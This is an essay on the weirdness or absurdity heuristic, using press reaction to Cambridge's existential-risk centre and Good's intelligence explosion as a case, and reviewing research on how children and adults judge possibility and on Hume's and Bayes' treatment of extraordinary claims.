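# The weirdness heuristic: rejecting claims because they sound strange, and the case of the technological singularity

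## What it means to reject a claim because it sounds strange

The weirdness heuristic is the rule of thumb that strange-sounding claims are probably false and can be dismissed without further study. People save a lot of time by using it on perpetual motion machines and emails from unknown princes, but they also use it on claims that turn out to be true. Writers on reasoning have given the reaction several names since 2007. They often discuss the technological singularity, the idea that machines able to improve machines could soon far exceed human intelligence.

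### The "Terminator centre"

In November 2012 the University of Cambridge announced plans for a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where researchers would study technologies that might cause human extinction. The founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the astrophysicist Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Their concerns included biotechnology, nanotechnology, extreme climate change and artificial intelligence.

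Press coverage of Cambridge University's planned research centre focused mostly on robots. The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* carried a picture of the Terminator, the killer robot of the 1984 film. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) introduced the plan with "believe it or not". Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, collected the headlines on the blog Practical Ethics, including "Killer robots? Cambridge brains to assess AI risk" and one about a "Terminator centre". In *Robot uprising to be studied*, Hill, a columnist for a local Canadian paper, called three of the listed dangers "perfectly reasonable" but dismissed the robots as "science fiction-y".

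Not all of this was mockery, and a silly headline doesn't prove that its readers rejected the claim. *Will machines kill mankind?* (Legge, 2012) included a picture of a Toyota robot playing the violin, and Rees told WNYC Studios that the generally positive response had amazed him. Price also answered the obvious objection in several reports. In *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (Hui, 2012), he said that people tend to regard the concern as "flakey", but that dismissing it is dangerous because nobody knows how serious the risks are or when they might arrive.

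The pictures did misstate the claim, though. Price was worried about "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us". He compared our position to that of gorillas, which are dying out because humans control their surroundings, even though humans have no particular hostility towards them. A reader who dismisses the idea of a malicious, red-eyed robot has therefore rejected a claim that nobody at Cambridge made.

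The worry came from an idea of I. J. Good, a statistician and wartime codebreaker who had worked with Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this rapid rise in machine intelligence an "intelligence explosion." The philosopher David Chalmers prefers to use "technological singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion that leads to intelligence far above the human level.

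Chalmers (2010) points out in *The Singularity* that other people use the word "singularity" differently. In a loose sense it covers any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable results. In a very strict sense it means that speed and intelligence go to infinity. If machines of human ability need two years to double their own speed, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the whole endless series fits into four years. This is physically impossible, as Chalmers says, but his own sense of the word doesn't require it. He set out Good's reasoning as premises that a critic can attack one at a time, partly because academics had mostly neglected the subject. He guessed, without offering evidence, that its "highly speculative flavor" may have put them off.

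### Heuristics, biases and resemblance

In psychology, "heuristic" is a neutral term. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes heuristics as simple rules that people substitute for difficult calculations, and compares them to the way the eye judges distance. The more sharply people see an object, the closer it seems. This rule is reasonable because distant things do look blurrier, but on a hazy day everything looks blurry, so people consistently overestimate distances. Such a consistent error is called a bias. Dismissing the rule as stupid doesn't get rid of the error, because the rule works on most days.

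Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example is the representativeness heuristic. When people are asked how probable it is that something belongs to a class, they judge how closely it resembles a typical member. In Tversky and Kahneman's illustration, Steve is a shy and tidy man with a passion for detail. When asked whether he is more likely to be a librarian or a farmer, people say librarian because he fits the stereotype, and forget that there are many more farmers.

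They forget the prior probability, which is how likely one judges a claim to be before considering the evidence. In one experiment, participants read short personality sketches of people from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. Some participants were told that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, the first set of participants should have given odds about 5.4 times as high that a given sketch described an engineer (70/30 divided by 30/70), but both sets gave essentially the same answers.

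The subjects knew how to use the proportions. With no sketch to read, they correctly put the chance that someone was an engineer at 0.7 or 0.3, depending on the mix. Then they read that Dick was 30, married, able and well liked, which had no bearing on either profession. They now put the chance at 0.5 whatever the mix, ignoring the proportions, which were the only useful information they had.

### Three names for the reaction

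Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and artificial intelligence, applied this psychology to strange claims in 2007. He used the name "absurdity heuristic" for people's tendency to judge an event improbable because it is untypical of what they know. He presented it as the opposite of representativeness, which makes a claim seem likely because it resembles what is typical. His examples included machines that think, eggs that unscramble themselves and dead people who come back to life.

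The absurdity heuristic is arguably already part of the representativeness heuristic. In Tversky and Kahneman's account, people assign a low probability when the resemblance is poor, as well as a high one when it is good. Yudkowsky suggested that the mind might have separate machinery for detecting absurdity, which would make his heuristic distinct, but he was speculating and ran no experiment. The name is still useful because it picks out the half of the process that ends inquiry. Someone who decides that thinking machines are absurd has no reason to ask anything else about them, whereas someone who decides that Steve is a librarian may go on to ask about Steve.

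Yudkowsky distinguished the heuristic from what he called absurdity bias. Most objects fall, so a story about an object that falls upward deserves suspicion. But helium balloons do rise, and anyone who can calculate how fast should trust the calculation over the feeling. He described three conditions in which the heuristic becomes a bias, including forecasts of the distant future. Later writers have not always kept this distinction. *EA can sound less weird if we want it to*, a post on the effective altruism movement's forum, quotes the writer Peter Wildeford calling the absurdity heuristic "a real bias", which implies that every use of it is a mistake.

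Scott Alexander argues that everyone has to reject some claims because they sound absurd. In Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, he defends having made fun of Neom, a Saudi plan for a building as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland. Even if he had carefully worked out that it would cost ten times its budget, he would still be assuming that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. He could research that too, but he would then be assuming that they have no secret construction technology. Every argument stops somewhere at a premise that its author accepts because doubting it seems absurd. Alexander objects to people who stop in the wrong place, such as the sceptics he read when young, who answered a book of studies on extrasensory perception by laughing at it. One test he suggests is to keep track of how often predictions come true. If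 events that a person gives a 1% chance happen a third of the time, that person is stopping too early.

Sandberg uses a broader term, the silliness heuristic, for when people glance at the surface of a message and decide "oh, that's just silly!" before considering it. He found four kinds of reasons why they do this.

Epistemic silliness is the closest to Yudkowsky's idea. A claim is silly in this sense if it looks like nonsense, offends common sense, has a tiny prior probability or lacks credible experts and evidence. Sandberg's example is the claim that demon summoners endanger the world, which nearly everyone would put in this category. He adds that people rarely estimate the prior probability and instead compare the claim with others that looked like it, then cite the lack of experts to end the discussion.

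A question is silly in the practical sense when its answer would change nothing for the listener. Someone who hears that the last stars will burn out in trillions of years may well believe it but not care to discuss it.

A claim is socially silly when taking it seriously would make listeners look foolish or associate them with people of low standing. Price (2013), in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, compared worrying about catastrophic risks to wearing a seat belt in a taxi. Many passengers don't wear one, perhaps out of optimism or because caution isn't cool, and he suspected that catastrophic risk had "similar image problems".

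A claim is politically silly when few people in the listener's community support it, when discussing it seems harmful to them, or when it offends a value they hold sacred. People who find the sale of organs unthinkable are likely to dismiss the claim that a legal market in kidneys would save lives, and no figure for lives saved will change their minds.

Of the four kinds, only the epistemic one has anything to do with whether the claim is true. Sandberg conceded in a reply to a reader that he might have described a family of related heuristics rather than one, but he thought the resulting behaviour was unmistakable. That seems right, and it also makes the reaction hard to argue with, because a person who says "that's silly" may not know which of the four is causing it.

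Silliness also spreads by contact, much as disgust does, so anything linked to a silly thing looks silly too, whatever its merits. Sandberg illustrated this with the Cambridge coverage. Editors like the contrast between staid old Cambridge and the study of the end of the world. They choose images that everybody knows, so the Terminator appears even where the researchers have explained that the danger is of another kind. Other outlets copy the story, and journalists base their next stories on the copies. Sandberg suggests that a researcher can escape this by talking about "reducing the risk of intelligence excursions", but then nobody will care about the results.

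The third name, weirdness heuristic, comes from discussion of artificial intelligence on the internet forum LessWrong. Posters there use it for the habit of judging a future with very capable machines improbable because it would be so weird, without having evidence against it. It is the least technical of the three names and fits the general habit best, because it doesn't imply a theory of how the mind detects strangeness.

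### Possible, probable, worth checking

A person who calls a claim silly has usually answered three questions at once: whether it is possible, whether it is probable, and whether it is worth checking. The answer can be yes to one and no to another, as it was in the Cambridge case.

Price and Tallinn argued that ordinary matter can think, because brains do it in a container the size of a skull. If that is right, intelligent machines are possible in principle, but this does very little to show that they are likely, since many possible things never happen. Tallinn had told Price in a Copenhagen taxi that in his pessimistic moments he thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving artificial intelligence as from cancer or heart disease. Price wrote that he hadn't seen a strong case for being that gloomy, but he helped to found the centre because he saw no good grounds for being confident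 that the risk was low either.

Sandberg answers the third question by comparing risks. If experts disagreed widely about whether a large asteroid would hit the Earth this century, most people would pay astronomers to find out, even if a hit was unlikely, but hardly anyone would pay for a study of demon summoning. He proposes that the effort spent on a claim should depend on how likely it seems beforehand, how much it would matter if true, and how much later effort a check could save. Rees made a similar argument using house insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire.

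Some risks must be small enough to ignore, and Sandberg tentatively suggested a threshold. With seven billion people alive, a risk of killing everyone that is below one in seven billion per year amounts to less than one expected death a year, so perhaps one could ignore it. He immediately doubted this rule, because arguments that count all future generations make the threshold much lower. It is also hard to show that a risk is so small. An argument that is 99.9% reliable fails one time in a thousand. If they are truly independent, three such arguments all fail together one time in a billion, and four fail together one time in a trillion. It therefore takes three or four good, independent arguments to establish a figure like one in seven billion, and a snap judgement doesn't provide any.

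However, high stakes alone can't determine which claims are worth checking. A demon that ended the world would be as bad as a machine that did, but nobody concludes that universities need to study demons. The reason for treating the two claims differently has to be their prior probability, and most people who reject a strange claim base that probability on how strange it sounds.

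## How people judge whether an unfamiliar event could happen

A person who calls a claim silly has often decided that it couldn't happen. Psychologists study how people make that decision using much less extreme examples than robot uprisings, such as keeping a zebra as a pet.

Few people have ever thought about whether someone could keep a zebra as a pet, so most have to work out an answer when asked. The question brings to mind what they know about pets and zebras. They may remember a similar case, such as someone who kept an elephant, or think of how a person could get a zebra or what would prevent it. These thoughts produce a feeling that a pet zebra is possible or impossible. People answer straight away if the feeling is strong, but may stop and think if it is weak. Researchers disagree about which kind of knowledge produces the feeling, and much of their evidence comes from young children,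 who give surprising answers.

### Children who reject onion juice

Shtulman and Carey (2007), in *Improbable or impossible?*, found that small children often doubt that unusual events could happen, although many adults assume children will believe almost anything because they believe in Santa Claus and the Tooth Fairy. In their first experiment, they asked 48 children aged 4 to 8 and 16 adults whether various events could happen in real life. Some events were ordinary, like eating an apple. Others were impossible, like walking through a brick wall or turning applesauce back into an apple. The rest were strange but possible, like drinking onion juice, keeping a zebra or growing a beard down to one's toes.

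Children and adults agreed about the ordinary events and the impossible ones. Adults accepted the strange events about as readily as the ordinary ones, but four-year-olds rejected them nearly as often as the impossible ones. Six-year-olds rejected about half of the strange events, and even eight-year-olds accepted fewer of them than adults did.

The children didn't object to unlikely events in general. When they saw a bag with ten blue marbles and one red one, they generally understood that someone who reached in without looking could pull out the red one. Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues (2026) point out in their research review, *Denying the possible*, that this test was easier in one respect, because the children could see every possible outcome and didn't have to think of any themselves. Still, a low probability doesn't seem to be what bothers them about onion juice. It must be strange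 in some further sense, and the reviewers suspect that nobody can define that sense until somebody explains why children object.

Other research groups have replicated the finding many times, including with children in China and Iran. Children also doubt unfamiliar machines, such as voice changers and motion detectors.

"Could" is ambiguous, so a child who says that a person couldn't have a pet peacock may mean that nobody should have one. Pabla, Shtulman and Friedman (2025), in *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality*, tested this with 159 children aged 4 to 7. They asked some of them, for example, whether someone could have a pet peacock, and the others whether someone had ever had one, which has nothing to do with permission. Both groups mostly said yes to ordinary events and no to improbable ones, with immoral acts like cheating in between.

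A child might think that having a pet peacock is possible and still guess that nobody has ever had one. In a second experiment, Pabla and her co-workers therefore told 5- to 7-year-olds that somebody said they had a pet peacock, and asked whether that could be true. The pattern was the same. This version is also the closest to how adults usually hear strange claims, which is from other people.

However, even children who say that every unusual event is impossible see some events as stranger than others. In *Improbable but Possible*, Shtulman, Goulding and Friedman let children who rejected an event choose between "kinda impossible" and "very impossible". For improbable pets such as a peacock or a skunk, 32% of the answers were "possible", 30% "kinda impossible" and 38% "very impossible". For impossible pets such as a dragon or a unicorn, 75% were "very impossible". In other studies, children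 found improbable events easier to picture than impossible ones, and took longer to judge the improbable ones.

### Three explanations

Shtulman and Carey argued that a child who tries and fails to imagine how an unfamiliar event could happen takes this failure as evidence that it couldn't. Goulding and colleagues call this the circumstances account. On this view, adults have learned to ask instead whether anything would prevent the event. An adult who can't think of anything that would stop a person from drinking onion juice will accept that it's possible, without working out how the juice could be made.

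The reasons people give fit this account fairly well. Young children often just repeat that the thing is impossible, whereas older children and adults name a fact or principle that would prevent it. But people may come up with reasons after they have decided. In one study, researchers asked 6- and 7-year-olds how a person might have got a pet peacock, and some suggested a pet shop. The children still overwhelmingly denied that such events could happen in real life. Thinking of a circumstance that would allow the event hadn't changed their minds. However, some of them also suggested a pet shop for unicorns, so they may have been describing how things would go in a story.

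According to the precedent account, people instead consider whether they know of a precedent, which is a past event similar enough to the new one to make it seem possible. In *Children affirm the possibility of improbable events*, Goulding and Friedman told 120 children aged 4 to 6 either ordinary or improbable facts before asking them about a related improbable event. Children who had just heard about someone with a pet elephant were more willing to believe that someone could have a pet zebra. Hearing about a pet dog didn't have this effect, and neither did hearing an improbable fact about something unrelated.

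People can have a precedent for an event without having heard of the event itself. Neither the children nor the adults in these studies had heard of pickle-flavoured ice cream, but the adults accepted that it was possible. If the precedent account is right, adults judge possibility the same way children do but have many more odd facts to compare with.

The precedent doesn't need to be a real event, as long as the person believes it happened. Goulding and colleagues describe a study in which religious children were more likely than secular children to think that a story character who parted mountains with a walking stick was real. The religious children knew the story of Moses and the Red Sea. When the unusual stories were less like religious ones, the two groups gave similar answers.

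Neither account explains well how younger children judge lying and other rule-breaking. Children lie, cheat and break things, so they know how people do it and have plenty of precedents. Yet younger children often say that a person couldn't lie to a parent or wear pyjamas to school.

The normative account holds that children don't fully separate what could happen from what should. Drinking onion juice is irregular and lying is wrong, so a child says that people can't do either. Adults use "can't" for both ideas, as in "you can't fly" and "you can't go in there", and many other languages have the same overlap. The account also explains why children err towards doubt. If they divide events only into expected and unexpected, they will group unexpected events with impossible ones.

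However, children reject onion juice more firmly than lying, the opposite of what we would expect if disapproval were the main cause. A child's view on whether an act deserves punishment is also a poor predictor of whether the child will call it impossible.

Goulding and colleagues suggest combining the three accounts. Children's expectations would explain why their first answer to anything odd is no. Precedents would explain why they accept some odd things, such as a plane with polka dots, since they have seen planes in many designs but know little about where alligators live. Causal knowledge would explain why further thought can change a child's mind. This is plausible, but the reviewers doubt that the existing accounts fully explain the findings. A theory built from the working parts of each account will also fit the known results almost automatically, so a proper test requires new predictions.

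### What carries over to adults

Adults accept that onion juice and pet zebras are possible, so we can't assume they make the children's mistake. Goulding and Friedman (2021), in *Possibility judgments may depend on assessments of similarity to known events*, looked for a subtler effect of precedent. They listed 80 events, from eating an apple to living for a thousand years, including 14 that they thought might become possible in the future. One group of American adults rated from 1 to 5 whether each event could ever happen. Another group rated whether they had heard of the event, or something similar, happening in real life. Events that were more familiar to the second group tended to seem more possible to the first, with a correlation of 0.92 between the average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match.

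Much of that correlation is unsurprising, because on almost any theory people will have heard of eating apples and consider it possible, and will know of nothing like eating lightning for dinner. Goulding and Friedman therefore removed the events that people typically rated as fully familiar or definitely impossible. The correlation among the remaining 18 events was still 0.61. This is better evidence, because adults who only considered whether a law of nature rules out an event would have no obvious reason to care whether anything similar had happened before.

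The finding is still a correlation between averages for just 18 events, and Goulding and Friedman acknowledge that it doesn't show how any one person judges an event. They also dropped 183 of the 303 people they tested, mostly for failing attention checks, though the results for the full sample were similar. They also worry that a five-point scale may measure how likely people think an event is, whereas possibility is strictly a yes-or-no matter. This matters less for the weirdness heuristic, because people also dismiss claims that seem possible but very unlikely.

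Judgments about old age show how adults might use precedent. Shtulman and Tong (2013) found that people usually agree that a person could live to 120 but not to 200. Few of them probably knew a biological fact that rules out 200. Goulding and colleagues suggest that people compare both ages with the oldest people they have heard of, who lived to somewhat more than 100, and find 120 close enough but 200 too far away. They may well be right to reject 200, but if they judge this way, they would reject it even if a treatment that let people live that long were a year away.

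Precedent can also make adults too ready to judge an event possible. They often say that a brain transplant or a journey across the Milky Way is possible, although nobody knows how to do either. Goulding and Friedman suspect that they do so because a brain transplant resembles a heart transplant and because people have been to the Moon.

Adults also show traces of the link between "could" and "should". Shtulman and Tong asked about strange actions, such as eating one's own dog after a car has killed it, and strange achievements, such as teleporting an object to a distant place. People who found more of the actions morally acceptable also thought more of the achievements were possible. This fits the normative account, though a general tolerance for strange things could explain both answers.

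### Answering in a second and a half

If adults have a quick sense of what is impossible and correct it when they think, hurrying them should reveal it. Phillips and Cushman (2017) tested this in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*. In one of their stories, described in Phillips (2017), Josh's car breaks down on the way to the airport. Participants judged whether he could hail a taxi, fix the car by banging on it, teleport to the airport, sneak onto public transport or sell his car in exchange for a ride. The full set had 144 events, each meant to be ordinary, improbable, physically impossible, immoral or irrational.

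In Harvard's *Me, steal?* (2017), half of the participants had to judge within 1.5 seconds whether an act was possible, and the other half had time to think. Those with time called a quarter of the immoral acts impossible, while those in a hurry called as many as half impossible. Hurried participants also called irrational acts impossible more often, though the difference was smaller.

Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, replicated the result for immoral acts in a registered report, a study whose plan a journal reviews before the data are collected. Acierno, Mischel and Phillips (2022), in *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, replicated it again with 240 actions. When hurried, their participants became more willing to call physically impossible actions possible, so they weren't just saying no to everything.

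Some of these answers may again come from how participants read the word "could". Pabla and colleagues note that even adults told to deliberate called immoral acts impossible more than a quarter of the time. Adults know that theft happens, so some participants were probably judging whether the acts were allowed.

Phillips thinks the quick reaction is often useful because a person with a problem could consider endless options, and leaving out the wrong or pointless ones saves time. Cushman told Harvard's reporter that ordinary people want to be practical and don't judge possibility as a scientist or philosopher would. If so, people sometimes call something "impossible" when they mean little more than that it isn't worth considering. That can be a reasonable judgment about stealing a car, but it isn't evidence of whether car theft happens.

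These experiments don't show that adults instinctively reject strange claims. Goulding and colleagues state that time pressure doesn't make adults more likely to call improbable events impossible. The findings about children therefore don't prove by themselves that adults first judge such events impossible, as children do, and then suppress that judgment.

The literature isn't entirely consistent about improbable events. Acierno and colleagues write in their introduction that people's default sense of what is possible often leaves these out too, but when they describe the replication in their own data, they report the effect of hurry for immoral and irrational actions. People under time pressure also seem to confuse what is unlikely with what is wrong. When Acierno and colleagues asked other participants whether the actions were morally acceptable, or ought to be allowed, those in a hurry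 were more likely to say no to improbable actions, even harmless ones. In one story, Emily realises that the cake she has baked for her son's class contains nuts, which one of the children can't eat. One of the improbable actions was that she discovers a nut-free cake in the house.

The choice of examples also limits what we can conclude from the experiments. Finding a spare cake or fixing a car by banging on it is lucky, so it is more like drawing the red marble, which even young children accept as possible, than like drinking onion juice. Adults in a hurry might accept lucky events but still reject conceptually strange ones, so a test of the weirdness heuristic would need conceptually strange examples.

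Adults, like children, take longer to judge improbable events than ordinary or impossible ones, which is one hint that strange events give them some trouble. They may be overcoming a first impression that the event can't happen, but a longer search through memory would cause the same delay.

### How strangeness fades

People don't have time to think carefully about every odd thing they hear, so they need a cue for when to do it. Ronfard and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Goulding and colleagues, propose that the cue is a feeling of uncertainty. When an answer comes easily and confidently, as it does for orange juice, people accept it. When they feel unsure, they look for mechanisms, principles or precedents. If they are right, young children are at a disadvantage both because they know less and because they are worse at noticing their own doubts.

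Ignorance can feel like certainty. A child who has no idea how anyone could make onion juice may be quite sure that it's impossible, so being able to notice doubt wouldn't help. If the child then learns how a juicer works, they may change their mind without getting any better at noticing doubt. Knowledge and self-monitoring also improve at about the same ages, so Goulding and colleagues conclude that the role of uncertainty is still unclear.

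Better evidence links a habit of reflection to accepting strange events. Shtulman and colleagues gave children nine brainteasers, such as "What do cows drink?" Many people first think of milk, and a child has to set this aside to answer water. Children who did well also accepted more improbable events, and in most comparisons this held after the researchers controlled for age. However, this doesn't show that reflection causes acceptance, and simply asking children to think harder hasn't worked, as they can picture themselves buying a peacock and still deny that anyone could own one.

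Specific information works better. In the same study, 128 children aged 4 to 12 judged a set of pets, ice creams and houses, had five to seven minutes of training, and then judged a new set. The training used a pet crocodile and onion ice cream as examples. The experimenter gave one group precedents, explaining that some people own pet elephants, tortoises and pythons. The experimenter gave the other group a mechanism, explaining that a person could find a baby crocodile in the wild, raise it in the backyard and feed it fish, but never claimed that anyone had done this.

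Both kinds of training worked about equally well. The children accepted 38% of the improbable pets and ice creams before training and 51% afterwards. They didn't become more likely to accept impossible ones, such as unicorns or lava-flavoured ice cream, and if anything grew slightly more sceptical of impossible pets.

The experimenter never mentioned houses, and the children's answers about them barely changed. They accepted 24% of the improbable houses before training and 23% afterwards, even though the experimenter had told every child that the strategy was a good way to decide what is possible. This result makes it unlikely that the children had just become more agreeable by the second round, and suggests that they had learned something about pets and ice cream without learning a general method. Older and more reflective children were no better at applying the advice to houses. Shtulman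 and colleagues considered whether the children just didn't know about any unusual houses, but thought this unlikely for the older ones, who would have heard of igloos and built houses out of Lego.

To make a strange event seem possible, an explanation also has to address what is strange about it. Goulding and colleagues describe an experiment in which learning how a juicer makes apple juice did not make children more willing to believe in cauliflower juice, but learning how it makes pickle juice did. The apple example showed how a juicer works, but the children still had to infer on their own that it could make juice from unusual foods.

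Other kinds of help made less difference. Children were somewhat more willing to accept strange events in faraway countries than in their own. Hearing that somebody had seen the event, or reading about it in a book, sometimes helped a little, but younger children still rejected improbable events more often than they accepted them. Parents may have an influence over time. In one study, children accepted more improbable events if their parents had speculated, while reading to them, about how such events could happen, for instance by suggesting that someone might tame a lion by getting it as a baby. These parents may differ from others in other ways, so their speculation may not be the cause.

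### Claims without a precedent

Most of these experiments are about pets, food and everyday behaviour, so applying them to larger claims requires inference. On the precedent account, a person who hears a claim unlike anything they know will search their memory, find nothing and feel that it can't happen. They would feel this whether the claim was true or false, since the first event of any kind has no precedent. Two people could hear the same argument and react differently because one happened to remember a closer case.

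Good's intelligence explosion is a claim of this sort. Nobody has watched machines improve one another until they far surpassed human beings, so a listener has to judge the idea by something similar. Someone who remembers how chess programs went from losing to beating the world champion might find it easier to accept than someone who can only think of the film The Terminator. If the juicer experiment is any guide, explaining how ordinary computers work wouldn't help much. The explanation would have to cover the strange step, in which a machine designs a better machine.

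If adults instead treat an event as possible unless something would prevent it, as the circumstances account holds, the lack of a precedent wouldn't matter to them. They would reject an intelligence explosion only when they thought they knew of an obstacle. One could test this by telling some people about a similar event and giving others an answer to the supposed obstacle, then comparing how many in each group change their minds.

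Goulding and Friedman have suggested a related experiment on something adults firmly believe is impossible, such as an object being in two places at once. The researchers would tell people a little about quantum superposition, in which a particle can be in a combination of different states. If people then became less sure that an ordinary object can't be in two places at once, a superficial resemblance would have been enough to weaken their sense of what is impossible.

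## When strangeness is a reason for doubt

John Locke's *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2* (1690) describes a Dutch ambassador telling the king of Siam that water in Holland sometimes gets so hard in winter that it could support an elephant. The king had believed the ambassador's other strange stories, but this one convinced him that the man was lying.

The king was wrong, but it is hard to say what mistake he made. Neither he nor anyone around him had ever seen solid water, and he had surely met liars before. The best case for the weirdness heuristic starts with examples like this, because they show that people who reject whatever conflicts with all their experience will sometimes reject a truth but may still have judged well on the evidence they had.

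### Contrary to experience, or only outside it

Locke thought that people can judge a report by what is commonly observed in similar cases and by how good the testimony is. If a witness says that a fire warmed a man, the two agree and nobody doubts it. When they conflict, people have to weigh them, and Locke didn't believe that anyone could give precise rules for doing so. One mistake he described is treating a belief as a principle, so that whatever is inconsistent with it "will not be allowed possible". People who do this reject other people's testimony, and often even what they see for themselves.

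David Hume proposed a rule in "Of Miracles", a chapter of *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1910 edition), which first appeared in 1748. A wise man, he wrote, proportions his belief to the evidence. A hundred observations on one side and fifty on the other leave him in doubt, while a hundred against one make him fairly sure. Hume applied the same rule to testimony, arguing that we trust witnesses only because experience has shown that they usually tell the truth. Experience also shows us which events usually happen. When a good witness reports something unusual, these two bodies of experience conflict, and the more unusual the event, the less we should believe the witness. The Romans said of such reports, "I should not believe such a story were it told me by Cato", a statesman they greatly respected.

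In the 1750 edition Hume added his own version of the Siam story, in which an Indian prince refuses to believe the first reports of frost. Hume wrote that the prince "reasoned justly" and that it naturally took very strong testimony to change his mind.

Hume set a stricter standard for miracles. Testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. When someone tells him that a dead man came back to life, he weighs the probability that the person is lying or mistaken against the probability that the event happened, and he rejects whichever would be the greater miracle.

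The prince's case created a problem for this argument. If uniform experience rules out a resurrection, it seems to rule out ice as well, at least in India. Hume replied that frost was not contrary to the prince's experience but merely "not conformable" to it, and he later explained the difference in a footnote. The people of Sumatra have always seen liquid water in their own climate, so a frozen river there would be a prodigy. But they have never seen Muscovy in winter, so they can't reasonably be sure what water does there. A resurrection is different because people in every country have seen that the dead stay dead.

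Hume's early critics thought this was evasive. One argued that a resurrection only reverses a familiar process, since everyone has seen living things die, whereas the prince had never seen anything like freezing. A more general problem is that people always apply their experience to conditions somewhat different from those in which they gained it. If different circumstances can excuse belief in ice, a believer in almost anything can appeal to them.

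The distinction works better as a matter of degree. Under the rule of succession, if something has happened n times out of n, the chance that it will happen again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A prince who has seen liquid water on 10,000 days and never ice should therefore put the chance of ice tomorrow at 1 in 10,002. But the formula assumes that tomorrow is another case of the same kind. This is reasonable for the prince's own garden and much less so for Moscow in January, because 10,000 warm days are weak evidence about a temperature he has never felt. He should consider ice in Moscow a good deal more likely than ice at home, although the formula doesn't give a figure for how much more.

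The prince could also look for an analogy, which is roughly what psychologists mean by a precedent. Hume thought analogy would have misled him, because water goes from liquid to solid all at once rather than thickening gradually as it cools. However, the prince had probably seen molten metal harden and steam turn back into water. Those cases would have given him a reason not to consider freezing absurd, though they wouldn't have shown him that water freezes.

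Good's intelligence explosion is more like winter in Muscovy than like a dead man coming back to life. The claim doesn't contradict anything people have observed, because nobody has seen a machine surpass every human at designing machines and then fail to set off an explosion. But the absence of contrary observations isn't evidence that the claim is true.

### How much evidence a strange claim needs

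Hume described weighing evidence as a subtraction, in which we deduct the weaker side from the stronger. Bayes' rule multiplies instead:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the prince gives the claim that rivers freeze a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, or odds of 1 to 999. A traveller then tells him about ice, and the prince thinks he is 50 times more likely to hear such a report if rivers freeze than if they don't. The odds become 50 to 999, or a probability of about 5%.

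So the prince is right to disbelieve the traveller. In about nineteen out of twenty cases like this one, the story would be false, though this one happens to be true. But suppose a second traveller, who comes from another country and has never met the first, tells the same story. If this report is also worth a factor of 50, the odds rise to 2,500 to 999, or about 71%, and the prince should now think that rivers probably freeze. A third such report would raise the probability above 99%, and he would be making a mistake if he still doubted the story then.

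The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Bayes' rule makes this precise. To make a claim more likely than not, the combined likelihood ratio of the evidence has to be greater than the odds against the claim, which for the prince were 999 to 1. The evidence doesn't have to be extraordinary in any other way. Two ordinary travellers are enough, so the rule doesn't require a single spectacular proof.

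The rule also shows why nobody should give a strange claim a probability of exactly zero. Zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so no amount of evidence could change the person's mind. Hume came close to assigning zero when he discussed the miracles reported at the tomb of the Abbé Paris in France. He admitted that respectable witnesses had testified to them before honest judges, and that hostile Jesuits had failed to expose them. He rejected the miracles solely because of their "absolute impossibility", which he thought any reasonable person would find sufficient. But his own account of how one proof can outweigh another only makes sense if the probability of a miracle is very small rather than zero.

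### Why repetition may add little

The prince can multiply the two likelihood ratios only because the travellers are independent. If the second had heard about ice from the first, his report would add almost nothing. Locke compared this to a rule of English law, by which a court would accept an attested copy of a record but not a copy of the copy. A claim that rests on one witness gets no stronger when hundreds of people repeat it. If anything, it gets weaker, because each person may have misunderstood the one before.

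The same is true of experiments. Suppose an experiment always gives a positive result if a claim is true and does so 2% of the time if it is false, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 50. If the false positives come from bad luck, a second run is like a second traveller. But if half of them come from a fault in the equipment that gives a positive result every time, a second positive result makes luck a very poor explanation but does nothing to rule out the fault. The combined likelihood ratio is then about 99 instead of 2,500. A claim that started at a probability of 1 in 1,000 rises to 5% after the first positive result, but only to 9% after the second. A thousand more runs on the same equipment would leave it at about 9%. If the second positive result had come from different equipment with no fault in common, the probability would have risen to 71%.

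Hume relied on independence in two imaginary cases, though he didn't call it that. In the first, authors in all languages agreed that the whole earth had been dark for eight days from 1 January 1600, and travellers from every country brought back the same tradition. He thought that philosophers should accept this as certain and look for the cause. In the second, all historians of England agreed that Queen Elizabeth had died on the same date, then reappeared a month after her burial and ruled for three more years. He wouldn't have believed this. He would have accepted that she seemed to die, and concluded that somebody had faked her death.

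He treated the two reports differently partly because he found a resurrection less like anything in nature than a long darkness. But the evidence also differs in a way that matters under Bayes' rule. Nobody could have arranged for people in every country to invent the same eight days of darkness. The historians of England, however many there were, would all have relied on what a few doctors and courtiers said they had seen, so a single conspiracy could have fooled them all.

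### Where false reports come from

In *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, the Oxford philosopher Peter Millican (2025) credits Hume with seeing that base rates matter, which people overlooked in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with the engineers and lawyers. But Millican also argues that Hume was wrong to assume that a given kind of testimony is equally strong whatever it reports. Richard Price, the minister who had Bayes' essay published, made the same assumption while arguing against Hume. He claimed that if a witness is wrong one time in ten, we should believe him nine times out of ten, however improbable his story.

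A medical test shows why Richard Price's claim fails. Suppose a genetic condition affects one person in a million and a test for it is right 99% of the time. If a million people take the test, about 10,000 healthy people will test positive, along with about one who has the condition. Almost every positive result is therefore wrong, even though the test is right 99% of the time.

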